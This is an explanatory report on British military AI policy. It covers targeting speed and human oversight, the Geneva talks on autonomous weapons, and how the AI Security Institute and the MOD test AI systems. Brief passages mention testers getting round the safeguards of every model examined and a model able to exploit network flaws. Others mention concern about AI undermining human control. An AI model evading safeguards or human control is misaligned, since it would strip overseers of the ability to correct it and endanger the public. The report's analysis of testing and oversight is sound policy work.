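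Ten minutes is also of little use if staff have no view of the target. Radio signals are often the quickest way to find an enemy unit, but RUSI explained that direction-finding becomes less accurate at long range and that an enemy can transmit false signals. Unless the target is somewhere remote, staff will often need a drone, aircraft or satellite to check it, and other units will want the same sensors. Some cases also need judgement, such as when a mobile phone mast may be helping the enemy fly drones but friendly civilians depend on it. Decisions like these take several stages, and RUSI expected them to limit how much faster targeting can become.

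The American military reportedly wants to go much faster, with 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, according to investigative media reports cited by the Guardian and described in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). At one minute per decision, 17 people would have to approve targets without a break. Approval at that pace could easily become a formality, especially since people tend to trust computer output. Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars, told Computer Weekly that speeding up targeting "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability" and would inevitably mean more civilian casualties. "Inevitably" is too strong, since some of the time saved could come from moving data faster, but his point about oversight holds wherever time is cut from human review.

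In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence warned of a "responsibility gap" between AI systems and the commanders who answer for them. It acknowledged that software can make responsibility less clear merely by sorting and filtering what a decision-maker sees, and said that a human must always be responsible. This rule identifies whom an inquiry should hold to account, but it does not give the officer any more time or information before the strike.

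### Faster checks and more junior commanders

The core team's principle about tempo is that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". RUSI replied that this "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards". Legal reviews and technical tests are extra steps, so they add time even when software performs them. RUSI likened the idea that they could increase tempo to expecting friction to speed up a moving object.

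Whether RUSI is right depends on what the checks are compared with. An automatic check against a list of protected sites is slower than no check, but it may be much quicker than emailing a lawyer and waiting for an answer. If the team meant only that checks should take less time than they do now, the aim is sensible. But the phrase "not constrain it" is broader. A safeguard sometimes has to stop an attack, and a team that took the phrase literally would have to count this as a failure.

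Besides arguing for slowing down, RUSI thought ministers and officials had grown too used to overseeing individual operations during the campaigns against terrorism, when planning could take weeks or months. In a war with hundreds of strikes a day, most decisions would have to pass to mid-level or even junior commanders. This is delegation to people, not to machines. RUSI expected some of those commanders to cause significant civilian harm, by accident or otherwise, and ministers to bear the political consequences. An MOD official pointed out that damage now appears instantly on social media and brings demands for ministers to account for it, which may make them less willing to delegate.

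The paper recommended that ministers accept more risk or set more precise limits for commanders. More precise limits look like the safer option, because a junior officer under fire may have little help in questioning a target that the software has ranked highly.

Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported the project behind the paper. RUSI said that it keeps its independence and that the views are the writers' own. Companies that sell defence technology would benefit from a larger market for targeting systems, so the sponsorship is relevant to RUSI's recommendation to invest in teams of people and machines. It gives less reason to doubt the criticism of the "tempo" principle, because a supplier hoping for quick approvals is unlikely to have asked for it.

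### The ethics panel

The MOD set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel to help it draft the ethical principles it published in 2022. The panel was informal and had no power to make decisions. The ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, both chaired the panel and received its advice. The same official shared responsibility for driving the use of AI across defence. Five of the panel's 15 members worked for the MOD, including the chair and Roly Walker, who later became head of the Army.

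The panel included outsiders with very different views, among them an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons and the law. But the UK Ministry of Defence said it had not involved the panel in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety. The outside experts therefore advised on general principles such as responsibility and reliability, but not on the policy most relevant to this dispute.

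### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. Britain has generally preferred existing law to a new treaty. According to UNA-UK, the United Nations Association's British branch, Britain held at an earlier round of the talks that current international law was sufficient to govern weapons from design to disposal. UNA-UK did welcome Britain's willingness to discuss how to ensure human control. In its 2022 policy, the MOD favoured "norms of use and positive obligations" and worried that rules tied to a particular technology would become outdated.

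The Red Cross wants a new protocol to the convention. It argues that autonomous weapons are already spreading fast and that their users will probably not know exactly who or what the weapons will hit. This is a serious difficulty for the British position, because existing law requires a commander to judge in advance whether an attack will distinguish civilians from combatants and whether the expected harm is proportionate. Those judgements are harder to make when the weapon selects the target later.

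In September 2025, 42 states declared that a set of draft rules could go to formal negotiation. They included France, Germany and 12 other NATO members, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain did not join them, even though it had repeatedly called the convention its preferred forum. When an MP asked that November whether the government supported negotiating a treaty in 2027, Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, replied for the Foreign Office that the convention was "the appropriate forum" because it was inclusive, expert and based on consensus. In a working paper, the United Kingdom (2025) described the expert discussions there as "constructive and detailed".

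The experts finished their work on 4 September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the chair of a preparatory meeting said they had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". This left the question of whether it would be binding to the review conference in November.

A clear majority at the conference backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The conference worked by consensus, so any country could block this, and Russia did. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how supporters weakened the text through the final night to win over Russia and the United States. By about 2am on 21 November, "protocol" had become "instrument". Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by 3:30am both had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns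 for legal rules on these weapons, but the outcome is not in dispute. The Associated Press reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

Britain was among the states that resisted a binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's account. The summary also lists France and Germany, which had said a year earlier that they were ready to negotiate. The two reports do not necessarily conflict, because a government can want negotiations and still prefer a non-binding outcome.

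British support for a treaty would not have changed the result, given Russia's refusal. The harder choice for Britain is whether to stay with a forum in which Russia has a veto. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to negotiate elsewhere. The MOD argued in 2022 that a process must include all the key actors to be effective. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states could negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Outside the convention, they could negotiate one without Russia's consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined it.

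## The AI Security Institute and who tests military AI

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision). It doesn't approve weapons. The MOD checks its own AI under its own rules, and the public sees much less of its results than of the institute's.

### The change of name

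Rishi Sunak created the institute when he was prime minister and called it the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, Starmer's technology secretary, renamed it on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's main concerns as AI that helps people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

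The announcement also included a new team to study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office. The institute would work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on cyber security.

For defence, the important partner was Dstl, the MOD's laboratory. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute and Dstl would assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI, the most advanced models. Dual-use knowledge has both peaceful and military uses. The chemistry that helps a company design a pesticide, for example, can also help someone make a nerve agent. Dstl has long experience of such weapons, and the Strategic Defence Review said the research body that would grow out of Dstl should treat chemical and biological defence as "the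 essential and urgent activity".

On the same day, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to explore using AI in public services. A separate unit negotiated the agreement, but ministers were still seeking favours from a company whose models their institute tests.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025).

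### Two meanings of security

"Security" in the institute's name mostly means protecting the public from AI that criminals or hostile states misuse, or that its operators lose control of. The review focused more on security through using AI to make the armed forces better at fighting, which is the purpose of Taskforce RAID and the Digital Targeting Web.

Some work falls between the two. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described two pilots in which frontier AI helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. The pilots were defensive, but finding a weakness in a network is also the first step in attacking it, and the targeting web's weapons include cyber operations.

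On paper, the institute's link to the defence programme is loose. The review's chapters on innovation, industry, the Navy, the Army and the RAF don't mention it. The review does tell the MOD to take part "wherever possible" in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a growth plan led by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which was then the institute's parent department. The omission is a little surprising. The reviewers expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) to have "profound implications for Defence" and noted that forecasts of the time until its arrival were getting shorter, so they might have been expected to ask who would test it.

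The UK government's *National Security Strategy 2025* came three weeks after the review. Its framework can accommodate both kinds of security, since it covers protection at home and "sovereign and asymmetric capabilities", including a stronger defence industry. techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* lists a commitment to maintain the AI Security Institute and help it attract and keep talented staff.

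That September a technology minister set out how the science department was helping to carry out the strategy. Narayan (2025), in *National Security*, mentioned both research through the institute and work with the MOD on "innovative capabilities", but did not connect them. A UK parliamentary committee later found a gap between the strategy's commitments and the government's plans to deliver them, so even a firmer promise of cooperation might not have led to much.

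The AI Security Institute's closest documented tie to the MOD is its partnership with Dstl on scientific risks. The institute has since moved to the Cabinet Office, according to its official page. The Cabinet Office leads planning for home defence, so the move brings the institute closer to the centre of national security policy, but not to the MOD's chain of command.

### How the MOD checks its own systems

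The MOD's main rules on assurance are in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal policy from November 2024. According to an outside summary, it requires the ministry's AI to comply with national and international law and to follow principles that include human centricity, reliability, and "bias and harm mitigation". It also covers quality, safety and security.

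The MOD must therefore look for bias, which ministers took out of the institute's remit three months later. Bias can matter a great deal in a weapon. For example, a recognition system trained mostly on pictures of Russian military trucks may struggle to distinguish them from farm lorries in a country not covered in its training data.

Neither Dstl nor the Defence AI Centre is a disinterested judge of whether the forces should use an AI system. Dstl belongs to the MOD and develops military AI as well as evaluating it. The Defence AI Centre, which the MOD set up in 2022, exists largely to help the forces adopt AI. Both, however, have expertise that an outside tester would struggle to match.

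The MOD also has its own safety regulators. The reviewers wanted one of them, the Defence Maritime Regulator, to be able to offer a "sandbox", an area of sea where the Navy and industry could try out autonomous vessels under more flexible rules. This would loosen regulation, but it could also produce better evidence, because trials at sea can show how a vessel behaves in traffic.

Record-keeping is weaker in at least one part of the ministry. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reported that the MOD leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to its response to a freedom of information request. If a model turned out to have a fault, the ministry would have trouble finding the documents it had affected, although policy papers are far removed from weapons and tracking every draft centrally would be excessive.

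### How the institute's tests differ

The AI Security Institute tests AI models, whereas the MOD has to judge a particular system in a particular job. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the institute's first public overview drew on two years of testing in areas including cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and influence on people. In Munich, Kyle said testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they examined.

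Such results don't transfer easily to a headquarters. In some cyber tests, the institute gave models internet access and switched off their developers' protective filters, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. This is a sensible way to find the most a model can do, but it shows less about how the model behaves for an ordinary customer. An officer would need different information, such as how often the model ranks a harmless vehicle as a threat when half the sensor data is missing.

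The institute has been more open than Kyle suggested it would be. He said that it would test models from any country and share the results with allies, but that it "can't discuss these results publicly". In April 2026, it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to have received the model for safety testing. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that Britain planned to publish, in July 2026, best practice on evaluating models. The MOD, by comparison, has praised Asgard's speed and precision but has not published an error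 rate.

But the institute cannot stop companies from releasing a system. Kyle promised that its tests were "not a barrier to market access", and eWeek reported in August 2026 that Britain had not announced mandatory testing before deployment. In October Kanishka Narayan, by then AI minister, told companies they should "not release the system" if they couldn't adequately control the risks, but he had no testing law to enforce and was relying on their judgement.

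On paper, the MOD has the stronger power to stop a system, because the system's duty holder can refuse to accept it, but that person works for the organisation that wants to use it. Sunak told The Star that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework", and the argument applies reasonably well to a ministry that buys, approves and uses its own weapons. It is weaker where a fault would endanger British troops, because the ministry then has a strong incentive to find the fault, but that incentive does not protect civilians in other countries.

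Neither the February 2025 announcement nor the October 2026 one mentions the institute testing a model for military use, and the factsheet's list of subjects doesn't include such testing. Secret tests are possible, given what Kyle said about sharing results only with allies. The institute may also affect military AI indirectly, when a defence supplier builds on a commercial model that the institute has already examined. The MOD would then know something about the model's weaknesses, but it would still have to test the finished product.

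### Whether the mission narrowed

One critic of the new name, quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias out of the institute's scope, and thought this might leave harms to people and society unaddressed. AI Now, an American research institute that studies the power of technology companies, also criticised the name. It thought the partnership with Dstl showed the government turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence and national security (AI Now, 2025).

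The first complaint is largely right. UKAuthority's critic pointed out that the government had promised to tackle some of these wider harms through the institute. That is hard to reconcile with Kyle's claim that the institute's priorities had always been the same. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, supported Kyle, saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". Both men may be accurately describing how the scientists spent their time, but the government still dropped its promise to look at bias.

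The institute's work since then gives less support to AI Now's complaint. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre had published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). By October the two were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for. Both efforts are meant to protect the public. Britain has certainly turned towards military AI, but the evidence for this is in the MOD's budget and Burnham's agreements with Ukraine and the United States.

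The institute's remit also still includes the risk of people losing control of AI. In Munich, Kyle said its scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and he called losing control of advanced systems "catastrophic". Ten months later, the institute's trends report covered autonomous behaviour and safeguards alongside cyber security, which fits Kyle's claim of continuity better than AI Now's reading.

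### The case for mandatory testing

Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in "guardrails such as mandatory testing and transparency around implementation". Without such guardrails, they argue, rapid spending on military AI may undermine the security it is supposed to provide. They are particularly concerned about reliance on American technology. They also note that the agreement with Ukraine will let Britain train military AI on battlefield data, which they think offers valuable insight into modern war.

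Two of their examples show what testing could and couldn't do. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war. Trials with realistic civilian traffic might reveal such a danger in a British drone if the testers were looking for it. The American strike on the school in Minab allegedly relied on out-of-date information. Reportedly, an algorithm identified the target and human overseers missed the mistake. A model could pass every test before deployment and still make that error if its data later went out of date. Preventing it would take regular checks on the data for as long as the system was in use.

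Since JSP 936 already requires assurance, making tests "mandatory" would change little if the same people carried them out and kept the results. Involving someone outside the project and telling Parliament what they found would matter more. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026) raises a related concern about secrecy and the MOD's reliance on private contractors. An independent tester would need access to a contractor's software, and the MOD would be wise to secure that access before signing the contract.

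The review's comments on procurement in general supply the main cost and delay objections to compulsory outside testing. The review said that the MOD already imposes "unattractive timelines, requirements, and costs on smaller companies", and recommended cutting the burden of defence standards and conditions by at least half. A compulsory outside test would add to that burden, and would be harder on a small drone company than on BAE Systems. Software can also change within days, so a six-month test might approve a version no longer in use.

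These are good reasons to make testing quick and to match it to the danger. A program that orders spare parts needs less scrutiny than one that ranks people as targets. The reviewers suggested that NATO countries recognise one another's well-founded testing. This would save time and money, but Britain would depend on its allies' standards.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. If an enemy learned that a system often mistook a certain decoy for a tank, it would build more of those decoys. But the MOD could say publicly which systems had passed an independent test and give the details to a parliamentary committee in private. The reviewers recommended more parliamentary scrutiny of the nuclear deterrent "under appropriate conditions", and a drone's error rate probably doesn't need tighter protection than that.

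Ministers are considering something similar for civilian AI. The October announcement said they would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, as part of the rules that protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. It did not mention the armed forces. If the plan goes ahead in that form, hospitals might have to report near misses involving AI under those rules, but a military headquarters whose software nearly picked the wrong building as a target would answer only to the MOD.
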